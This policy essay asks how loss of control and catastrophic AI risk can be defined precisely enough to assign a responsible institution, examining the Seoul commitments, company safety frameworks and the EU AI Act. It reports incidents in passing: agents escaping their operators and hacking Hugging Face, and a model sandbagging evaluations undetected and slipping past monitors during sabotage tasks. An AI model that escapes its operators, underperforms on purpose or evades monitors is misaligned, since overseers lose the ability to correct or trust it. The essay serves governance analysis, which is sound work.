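# Defining loss of control and catastrophic AI risk precisely enough to assign a responsible institution

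## What a definition must settle before a body can be made responsible

Governments, AI companies and scientists usually discuss the gravest harm that artificial intelligence might do in terms of loss of control and catastrophic risk. Loss of control means, broadly, that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or very large damage. Either can exist without the other. A system that nobody can stop may hurt no one, and a terrorist could design a weapon with the help of a chatbot that remains under human control. Both terms mostly concern general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide range of tasks, and especially the most capable of these, known as frontier AI. Company pledges, statutes and scientific reports now contain definitions that do not match. For instance, the companies that signed the Seoul commitments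 pledged to act on severe risks that each company itself deems intolerable, while EU law has a category of systemic risk, which an AI Office supervises.

The mismatch matters in practice when something goes wrong. An AI agent is a system that takes a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out with tools such as a browser, a code editor or an email account. Suppose a company's agents escape their operators' control and start working on other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Whose job is it to stop them, and could an official find the answer in the texts now in force?

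Public bodies that deal with AI risk have different remits. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) contrasts South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which has loss of control in its mandate, with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works mainly on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes oversight of loss of control as spread across partly overlapping instruments, with no single end-to-end system. California, New York and the EU have laws on reporting AI incidents, but The Future Society, an advocacy organisation, points out that reporting an incident is not the same as responding to it, and that no US federal plan covers what happens once a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss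 of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, and recommended that governments first agree on a shared definition.

### Owning a risk

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which adopts the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) vocabulary of risk management unchanged, defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". The owner needs both. Accountability means that somebody can call the owner to answer for the result, and authority means that the owner can change the result by forbidding something, switching it off or paying for a safeguard.

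Responsibility requires both the power to act and accountability for the outcome, and it is easy to assign one without the other. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the UK government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" involving AI, as Whittaker reports in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. Voters would still hold ministers to account. Conversely, the firm that runs a data centre can cut the electricity to a rogue agent in seconds, but may owe the public no explanation if it chooses not to.

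The ISO vocabulary is limited to risks "faced by organizations" and defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. A company that follows it will name someone to own the risk to the company's objectives. Deaths among people outside the company count only to the extent that the company or a law has made them its concern. The vocabulary treats public authorities as organisations, so a ministry can own a risk too, but someone has to assign it that responsibility.

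In Britain, the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government, designates a lead department for each type of emergency. A minister told Parliament, in the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th June 2026*, that a single department owns each risk. But the published list, the UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, last updated in August 2023, sometimes names more than one. For example, the Cabinet Office and the Home Office share the entry for terrorist attacks on government. The guidance also warns that a lead department never carries sole responsibility.

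The list also separates owning a risk before anything happens from owning the response once it has, two jobs that people tend to confuse. If a dangerous pathogen escapes from a workplace in England, the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace regulator, leads on prevention and the health department leads on the response. For floods, the environment department handles the response and the department for housing and communities handles recovery. In the largest emergencies, the Cabinet Office takes over the response while the lead department still owns the risk, an arrangement that the UK Government wrote into its crisis handbook in April 2025. According to Civil Service World's *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*, the public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic had called on the government to abolish the lead-department model for whole-system emergencies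 and put the Cabinet Office in charge. Ministers agreed to a bigger role for the Cabinet Office but kept the lead departments.

With AI, managing the risk beforehand and managing the response probably require different powers. Whoever manages the risk needs some control over training, testing and release. Whoever manages the response needs access to what a runaway system depends on, which Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists as data centres, networks, power, production plants and robots. He also notes that little work exists on what to do after control is lost. The definition also has to work on different timescales, because a regulator can take months to decide whether a model is too risky to release, whereas a duty officer may have an hour to decide whether an event is an emergency.

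Even a good list can go out of date. The 2023 list gives the science and technology ministry the lead on disruption to telecommunications, whether caused by a cyberattack or a software failure, so that ministry would have led the response if an AI agent had brought down a phone network. The government dismantled the ministry in the summer of 2026. According to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026), overall AI strategy is now in the Cabinet Office and AI growth, innovation and infrastructure are in the business department, but more than seven weeks after the ministry was dismantled, it was still not settled where some of its functions would go. No wording in a definition would have prevented this, but a fallback helps. In Britain, when the lead is unclear, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on which department should take it, and leads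 in the meantime if necessary. No institution does this between countries. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, suggests that the UN's digital technology office could develop protocols for AI incidents that cross borders.

Owning a risk is also different from being liable for it, although much of the current argument about agents is about liability. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in the law, especially concerning the developers of models. In October 2026 two US senators announced a bill under which both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them could face civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The *International AI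 Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that when many agents are at work, it may be hard to tell when and how a failure occurred. Even if lawmakers settled all of this, they would have decided only who is liable. The prospect of liability might well make companies more careful beforehand, but it would not give anyone the duty or the power to cut off a network during an emergency.

### Misuse and malfunction

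Misuse is harm that a person intends and AI assists. Malfunction is harm from an AI system behaving as nobody intended. Governments often allocate work by whether harm was intended. In the British list, an accidental leak of a pathogen belongs to the health department and a deliberate release to the Home Office. But one institution can handle both. The Food Standards Agency leads on contaminated food in England whether the contamination was an accident or a crime, so it can start work before anyone has established intent.

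The United States has begun to distinguish explicitly between a loss of control over an AI agent and an attack that uses one. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, describes voluntary practices that three federal agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published on 16 October 2026. The practices define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight and that neither an operator nor an adversary directed. If an adversary directed the action, it is an ordinary attack, even though the tool is unusual.

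Gruetzemacher draws a different distinction, in terms easily confused with the American ones. In "adversarial" loss of control, the AI system itself works to undermine human control. "Accidental" loss of control arises from the way systems combine, for instance when many agents interact faster than people can supervise them. Both are malfunctions in the sense above, since nobody intended either, but they call for different responses. For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, which are cut-offs installed in advance that trip automatically, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. For a system that adapts and resists, he recommends planned escalation, which he thinks requires authorisation at the level of national security. If he is right, the institution best suited to respond depends on the cause even among malfunctions, because a regulator could order the circuit-breakers but could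 hardly order the shutdown of a national grid.

Cases that mix misuse and malfunction are hard to assign. Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to break into one company, and the agent then breaks into nine more without being told to. The first break-in is misuse, and the rest look like malfunction. If the police are responsible for misuse and a technology regulator is responsible for malfunction, each can sincerely believe that the case belongs to the other. This is a boundary dispute, a disagreement over whether a case falls under one body's remit, another's, or nobody's. In the first hours of an incident, responders may not even know whether a criminal was involved.

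### Four ways to define a grave risk

A useful definition contains a trigger, a condition that obliges someone to act once it is met. It usually also contains a threshold, the stated level of something at which the trigger counts as met. Definitions of grave AI risk differ mainly in what they set the threshold for. Each kind below comes with an invented example.

The most familiar way to define an AI catastrophe is by the harm it causes, for example as an event that kills 200 people or destroys property worth $5 billion. Such a definition is easy to understand, and investigators can count the losses after the event, although they may argue for years about whether the AI caused the deaths. Before the event, the definition can be applied only by forecasting the harm, so much depends on who makes the forecast. A harm threshold need not be a number. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic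 AI Risk* (2025), a study of Chinese policy, counts an event as an AI catastrophe if the deaths, injuries or material damage are at least "on the scale of a major natural disaster". This comparison fits Chinese policy, because China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

A definition by capability classifies a model by what it can do, such as "A model is dangerous if it can break into a bank's payment system without human help." It can apply before anyone comes to harm, if there is a good test. A recent US executive order uses this kind of definition, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Under the order, officials measure advanced cyber capabilities against a classified benchmark, and a model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered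 frontier model". The government then asks participating developers to provide the model for up to 30 days before its first release to trusted partners. The Federation objects to the director of the National Security Agency both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it.

Some properties of a model are easier to establish than its capabilities. The one most often used is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A rule might, for example, place any model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations under supervision. The developer knows the figure in advance, and an inspector can check it against the hardware. But compute is only a proxy for capability. No particular danger begins at 10²⁷ operations, and a smaller model with better training data may be more capable than one above the threshold.

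The last kind depends on whether people can still stop the system. It might say, for example, "An AI system is out of control if it is still running an hour after its operator ordered it to stop." This definition can be met without any deaths and by a model of any size. Which cases count depends heavily on how complete the loss must be. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI described a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is stricter, requiring that the system be outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher adopts the report's wording because it leaves only the extreme cases, and he concedes that the field has no agreed definition.

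The choice of definition changes which cases anybody sees. A fairly small model that is very good at hacking might escape from a laboratory, ignore its operator for a day, damage nothing and then stop. The invented definitions based on capability and control would both cover this case, but those based on harm and compute would not. Only the compute definition would cover a very large, obedient model that never leaves the laboratory.

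### Rules and standards

Lawyers have an older way of sorting definitions, by when their content is decided. A speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour is a rule because the legislature set the limit before anyone drove. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard because a court decides afterwards what reasonable care required, given the road and the weather.

The classic economic treatment is by Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*. Rules usually cost more to create, since somebody has to do the research and settle the details at the start. Standards usually cost more to use, both for the people who must guess what the law requires of them and for the adjudicator who must later apply it to what they did. From this it follows that the number of cases matters. Let a rule cost *R* to write and *r* each time someone applies it, and let a standard cost *S* to write and *s* each time.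 Over *n* cases the rule is the cheaper of the two when

*n*(*s* − *r*) > *R* − *S*.

If the rule costs 100 to write and 1 per case, and the standard costs 10 to write and 4 per case, the rule costs less in total after 30 cases.

This reasoning seems to favor standards for AI catastrophes, which everyone hopes will be rare, and rules for frequent events such as model releases, safety tests and minor escapes. There are two reasons for caution. First, Kaplow notes that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. A company about to release a model needs that answer within the week. The second reason is specific to AI. A standard gets its content after the act, which assumes that a court or agency will still be able to supply it. That assumption is safe for a car crash, but after a harm that nobody can reverse, a judgment may settle who was at fault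 and do little else.

Whether a law is a rule or a standard does not determine how precise it is. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how detailed a law is from when someone supplies the detail. A compute threshold is a crude rule that will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. A standard can become very detailed once courts have decided enough cases under it. The classified cyber threshold is an odd hybrid. Officials fix its content beforehand, as with a rule, but a developer without access to the benchmark cannot work out whether a model will meet it, and so loses the main advantage that rules are supposed to have.

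### Five questions for every definition

The same five questions apply to a pledge, a statute or a scientific report.

1. What triggers it? The answer may be a harm, a capability, a property of the model, a state of control or some mixture, and it may or may not depend on whether a person intended the result.

2. At what level? A definition can give a number, a comparison ("on the scale of a major natural disaster") or an adjective such as "severe". An adjective leaves the threshold for somebody to set later.

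3. Who decides? This takes in two decisions, setting the threshold and finding that a particular case has reached it. A company, a regulator, a court or an intelligence agency might make either, and the same body might make both.

4. When, before or after the harm? A trigger that works only afterwards can allocate blame and the costs of recovery. Prevention needs one that someone can apply while the model is still in the laboratory, and an emergency response needs one that someone can apply within hours, on poor information.

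5. Who must then act? An answer has to name a body and give it both the duty and the power to do something. "Governments should cooperate" names nobody, and a duty to file a report leaves open what the recipient must do on reading it.

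## The Seoul commitments: severe risks that each company deems intolerable

In November 2023, governments at the first AI Safety Summit warned in *The Bletchley Declaration by countries attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They said the harm could come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control", but they did not define how severe it must be to count as catastrophic.

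At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments secured voluntary promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from sixteen companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

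### The eight paragraphs

Each company committed to publishing a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the following summit, in France. The full text, which the AGORA policy database reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), does not define "severe". It defines frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. On a strict reading, a model drops out of scope once its rivals overtake it, even though it can do as much damage as before.

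In paragraph I, the companies promise to assess risks before they deploy a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should also consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".

The most important definition here is in Paragraph II, which says companies will set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". It doesn't say who decides what is intolerable, but this must be the company, since the company sets the thresholds and assesses whether a model has breached them. The company should take input from "trusted actors", including, as appropriate, the government of the country where it has its headquarters. It should also explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. If a Californian company's model could endanger people in Kenya, the Kenyan government has no role under this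 paragraph unless the company invites it.

A note at the end allows companies to define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other factors. It adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify who would assess this.

Paragraph III asks companies to explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by changing how a model behaves or by protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Under Paragraph IV, a company may develop and deploy a model further only if it assesses that the remaining risk is below the threshold. "In the extreme", it must not develop or deploy the model at all if it believes its mitigations cannot bring the risk below the threshold. Each company sets its own threshold and estimates the remaining risk itself.

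The other four paragraphs concern how companies will keep the promise. Companies will keep investing in their ability to assess risks (V) and will assign roles, responsibilities and resources internally (VI). They will be open with the public, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit, and will share more with trusted actors such as their home governments (VII). They also agree to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their models and their adherence to their own framework (VIII), so a company can satisfy this last paragraph by explaining that no outsider takes part.

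Many signatories were late in publishing their frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, showed in early 2025 that seven of them had not yet published one, including Mistral AI, NVIDIA and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices. The commitments do not provide for a penalty.

### The thresholds that ministers planned

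The day after the companies signed, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The governments planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without mitigation, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France.

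The ministers gave two examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks. One is the ability to give non-state actors meaningful help in developing, obtaining or using chemical or biological weapons. The other is a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", whether by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by replicating and adapting without explicit human approval. The word "propensity" widens the second example considerably, because it covers what a model tends to do as well as what it could do if asked. Neither example includes a numerical threshold, such as how much help counts as meaningful.

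The two Seoul texts would have complemented each other if the ministers had finished this work. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would set the thresholds at which risks become severe. Without a public threshold for "severe", each company decides which risks it has to address as well as how much of them it will tolerate, when only the second decision would have been left to it.

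Britain promised "shared risk thresholds" in its press release, which was stronger than what the ministers had signed, since their undertaking on thresholds does not include the word "shared". China took part in the summit but is not listed as a signatory, although one Chinese company had signed the commitments a day earlier.

Summits followed in Paris in 2025 and in Delhi in 2026, but neither seems to have produced the thresholds. The best evidence is that companies are still asking for them, which they would not need to do if governments had already agreed on where severe risk begins. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek news report, describes OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for a common technical basis for measuring capabilities and judging whether safeguards are adequate. National governments would choose whether to put it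 into law, and OpenAI specified that it did not mean a system for licensing or approving models. Around the beginning of December, OpenAI went further and proposed shared limits on capability, with companies having to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass one.

Even the unit of measurement is unsettled. OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

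### What "severe" means at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used the same order of economic damage to define catastrophic risk, together with severe harm to or the death of "many individuals". OpenAI therefore now calls severe roughly what it used to call catastrophic, with "many" raised to thousands. An accident that killed 300 people and did little economic damage would not count as severe under this definition, though some United States statutes set much lower thresholds.

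OpenAI uses the number to choose which capabilities to track, and it does not trigger anything directly. A capability qualifies if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, if OpenAI can measure it, and if the harm would be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI notes that Meta's framework partly informed these criteria. Three capabilities currently meet them, and each has a High and a Critical threshold.

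| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives meaningful help to people with basic technical training in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities | Develops working exploits for unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
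| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A model that reaches High needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations. A board committee oversees the decisions.

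The table omits some of what the ministers called potentially severe. OpenAI lists autonomous replication and the ability to undermine safeguards as "research categories", which have no High or Critical level. It considered the threat models for replication too immature. It also dropped persuasion from the framework because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. Each choice may be reasonable, but together they leave loss of control without its own threshold. The closest threshold is for self-improvement, where OpenAI worries that research might accelerate beyond what people can oversee.

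Other companies' terms do not correspond directly to OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also sets thresholds by capability, which it calls "critical capability levels". Its protections begin to apply at these levels, so they are closer in function to OpenAI's High than to its Critical. An official told only that a model was "critical" would need to ask which company had made the judgment.

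In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate document to show how its practices match new laws in California and the EU. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines systemic risk to include foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, so the company's own vocabulary now appears in its legal compliance. The EU's code of practice also lets companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to a regulator's oversight. OpenAI (2026) said then that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. In August the company promised a revision, but none appears to have followed by early December, which would leave the April 2025 definition in force.

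### Anthropic removes its pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, drops an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

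This may have broken the Seoul commitments. In Paragraph IV, companies promise not to develop a model if they cannot keep its risks below the threshold, and there is no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind. However, the opening of the commitments allows companies to change their approaches, "given the evolving state of the science", if they publish the changes and their reasons. Anthropic could argue that it changed its approach publicly, as this permits. A critic could reply that its reason was related to competition, while the clause refers to science.

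I find the critic's reading of the words more natural, but nobody has the job of choosing between them.

The commitments do not create a panel to rule on breaches, and they do not give that power to the two governments that secured them. The company could also have reached the same result more quietly by raising its threshold.

After dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. According to InfoCom, it told TechCrunch that it had decided this independently of any security incident. A company can still pause voluntarily without a pledge, but outsiders lose a condition they could point to when they think it should.

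Another clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported this as a willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a competitor already had, whereas OpenAI had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". The clause is stricter than this suggests, because OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition prevents two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other in turn, but the level of care required of OpenAI would still depend partly on the least careful developer.

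### OpenAI releases a model that it rates Critical

The Critical threshold remained hypothetical until 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an upcoming model, Astra. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for deployment. The company said it paused because of the evidence about Astra and the July attack on Hugging Face by other OpenAI agents. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

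On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating. In tests against a hardened browser, Astra had found previously unknown flaws and chained them to run commands on the host computer. It had also gained full administrator rights on a hardened operating system. In the same announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber functions at first. The broadly available version had safeguards that might also interrupt legitimate work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted.

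While OpenAI regarded Critical capability as only possible, it restricted development but did not stop it. By the time it declared that Astra had crossed the threshold, it had already judged the safeguards sufficient. So OpenAI never publicly held both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were inadequate, which is the situation the halt rule exists for. OpenAI can defend this because the framework requires extra safeguards for a model that is forecast to reach Critical and reserves the halt for one that has. Someone who read the framework in 2025 might well have expected a complete stop on 7 August, though they would also have read that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

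The release did not depend on the threshold in the table, either. A Critical rating means that OpenAI needs very strong safeguards, and whether the remaining risk is intolerable then depends on the words "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Further layers of classifiers and monitoring cover some of what gets past the refusals, but the framework gives no figure for judging whether this is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, had already argued that it was very unclear what level of assurance would suffice, even for the High standard.

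Astra is also relevant to the ministers' second example, the evasion of human oversight. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The paper also reports more reassuring findings, above all that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions. In the ministers' terms, the model had some of the capability to evade oversight but less of the propensity. Their thresholds were supposed to determine whether such a combination amounts to a severe risk.

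### Who should set the threshold

The main arguments for letting companies set thresholds are that they can act quickly and have the relevant knowledge. OpenAI's evaluations of Astra took a few days, and it announced its conclusion the morning after reaching it. A ministry would have needed the same access to the model and the same experts, and a legislature writing the cyber threshold in 2023 would probably have written it badly. When the companies signed at Seoul, Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

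Companies can also write precise triggers. Under OpenAI's monitoring procedure, described in August, a likely violation of a critical security boundary sends an alert to the company's safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This covers loss of control better than anything in the table of capabilities, because it specifies an event, a deadline and the people who must act, and it applies before anyone has established the model's intentions.

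Companies have sometimes judged against their own interest. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, although it could have argued for High because the Critical threshold requires "many" systems and the evidence came from a limited number. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

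They also show the weakness of the arrangement, since everything depended on the company's willingness to bear the cost. OpenAI, which stood to gain from the release, wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests it cited, interpreted the results and decided that its own safeguards were adequate. It promised to work with government agencies on testing, but a tester who disagreed would have had no say in the decision. Even an honest company may give itself the benefit of the doubt, and a dishonest one can comply with the Seoul text by choosing a high enough threshold. Competition makes this worse, as OpenAI implies when it argues that common standards would keep more cautious companies from being put at a disadvantage.

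Several people who welcomed the commitments in 2024 expected governments to build on them. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, thought regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, called them a foundation for domestic regulation. There was already reason to doubt voluntary promises. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three had yet to give the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

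The scheme only partly assigns responsibility for these risks. Each company has authority over its model until release and keeps some afterwards through monitoring and access controls. But it is accountable only through the explanations it publishes and whatever its own board demands. If a company tells its home government that a model has crossed a threshold, the government has no duty to act. If the company decides that the model is still well short of the threshold, no public body has to check. OpenAI's December proposal for shared limits would change who writes the thresholds, but it leaves open how anyone would enforce them and what role governments would have.

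## The EU rules: systemic risk and the AI Office

The European Union has a law on these risks and a public body to enforce it, neither of which the Seoul commitments provide. The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its duties for the makers of general-purpose models began a year later, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them through its AI Office. The heaviest duties fall on the providers of models "with systemic risk". A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act therefore has to settle what a systemic risk is and which models pose one. (The International AI Safety Report uses the same phrase for AI's wider effects on society.)

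### The definition in Article 3(65)

The official wording is on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, with no minimum for either. A risk must meet three further conditions to be systemic.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", so the threshold rises whenever a more advanced model is built. As under the Seoul commitments, a model's risks can therefore stop meeting the definition once other models surpass it. It also becomes harder to show that a risk is "specific" to high-impact capabilities as a capability spreads. Once small, cheap models can plan an attack on a water utility, the provider of the most advanced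 model can argue that the risk no longer meets this requirement, even though the danger to the public has grown.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". The Act refers to the market because the EU passed it mainly under its power to regulate the internal market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because reasonably foreseeable effects count, a regulator can act before anyone is harmed. But the Act sets no threshold in deaths or euros, so "significant" is a standard in the legal sense, and a court might have to decide whether an accident that killed twenty people meets it. Harm outside the EU counts only if its effects reach the EU market, as those of a very large disaster presumably would.

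Finally, the risk must be one that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer of a model, through the companies that build products on it, to the people who use them. This condition fits a flaw in a model that thousands of businesses have put into their products, because the flaw travels with the model. It fits less well when an agent breaks out of its developer's test environment, because the agent has not travelled along any value chain. A regulator could answer that the risk only has to be one that *can* propagate, and that the same fault would have reached customers if the developer had put the model on sale.

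The definition does not depend on intent, so it covers both misuse and malfunction. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, gives examples (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online copy). They include harmful bias, disinformation, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, and an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city. This breadth means that a case cannot be left without a responsible body merely because nobody knows whether a person meant the harm. It also means that a biased chatbot and a self-replicating agent may belong to the same legal category.

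### Counting operations instead

Experts could argue for months about whether a particular model meets these conditions. Article 51 sets a much easier test, which applies to models rather than risks. It classifies a model as having systemic risk if the model has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point), so nobody has to show a significant impact or propagation at scale.

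The European Commission's *Recital 111* page explains that training compute was one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities when the Act came into force, and that people may discover the full range of those capabilities only after the model's release. The compute count includes every activity meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training (the main stage, on huge amounts of data), generating synthetic data, and fine-tuning.

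An invented example shows how the count works. For most language models a good approximation of the compute *C* is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, the word fragments on which it trains. The 6 arises because each parameter needs about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training procedure corrects it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data needs

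6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

operations, a tenth less than the threshold. If synthetic data and fine-tuning take another 2 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies. Ten thousand chips that each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

The provider can do this calculation before training starts, so the Act requires early notice. Under Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it.

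However, the threshold can miss dangerous models. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with a trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active at a time, needs 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. That is just over a third of the threshold, yet the model might outperform the one in the example above. The threshold also excludes compute used after release, although a model can often do more if it reasons for longer before answering or has better tools.

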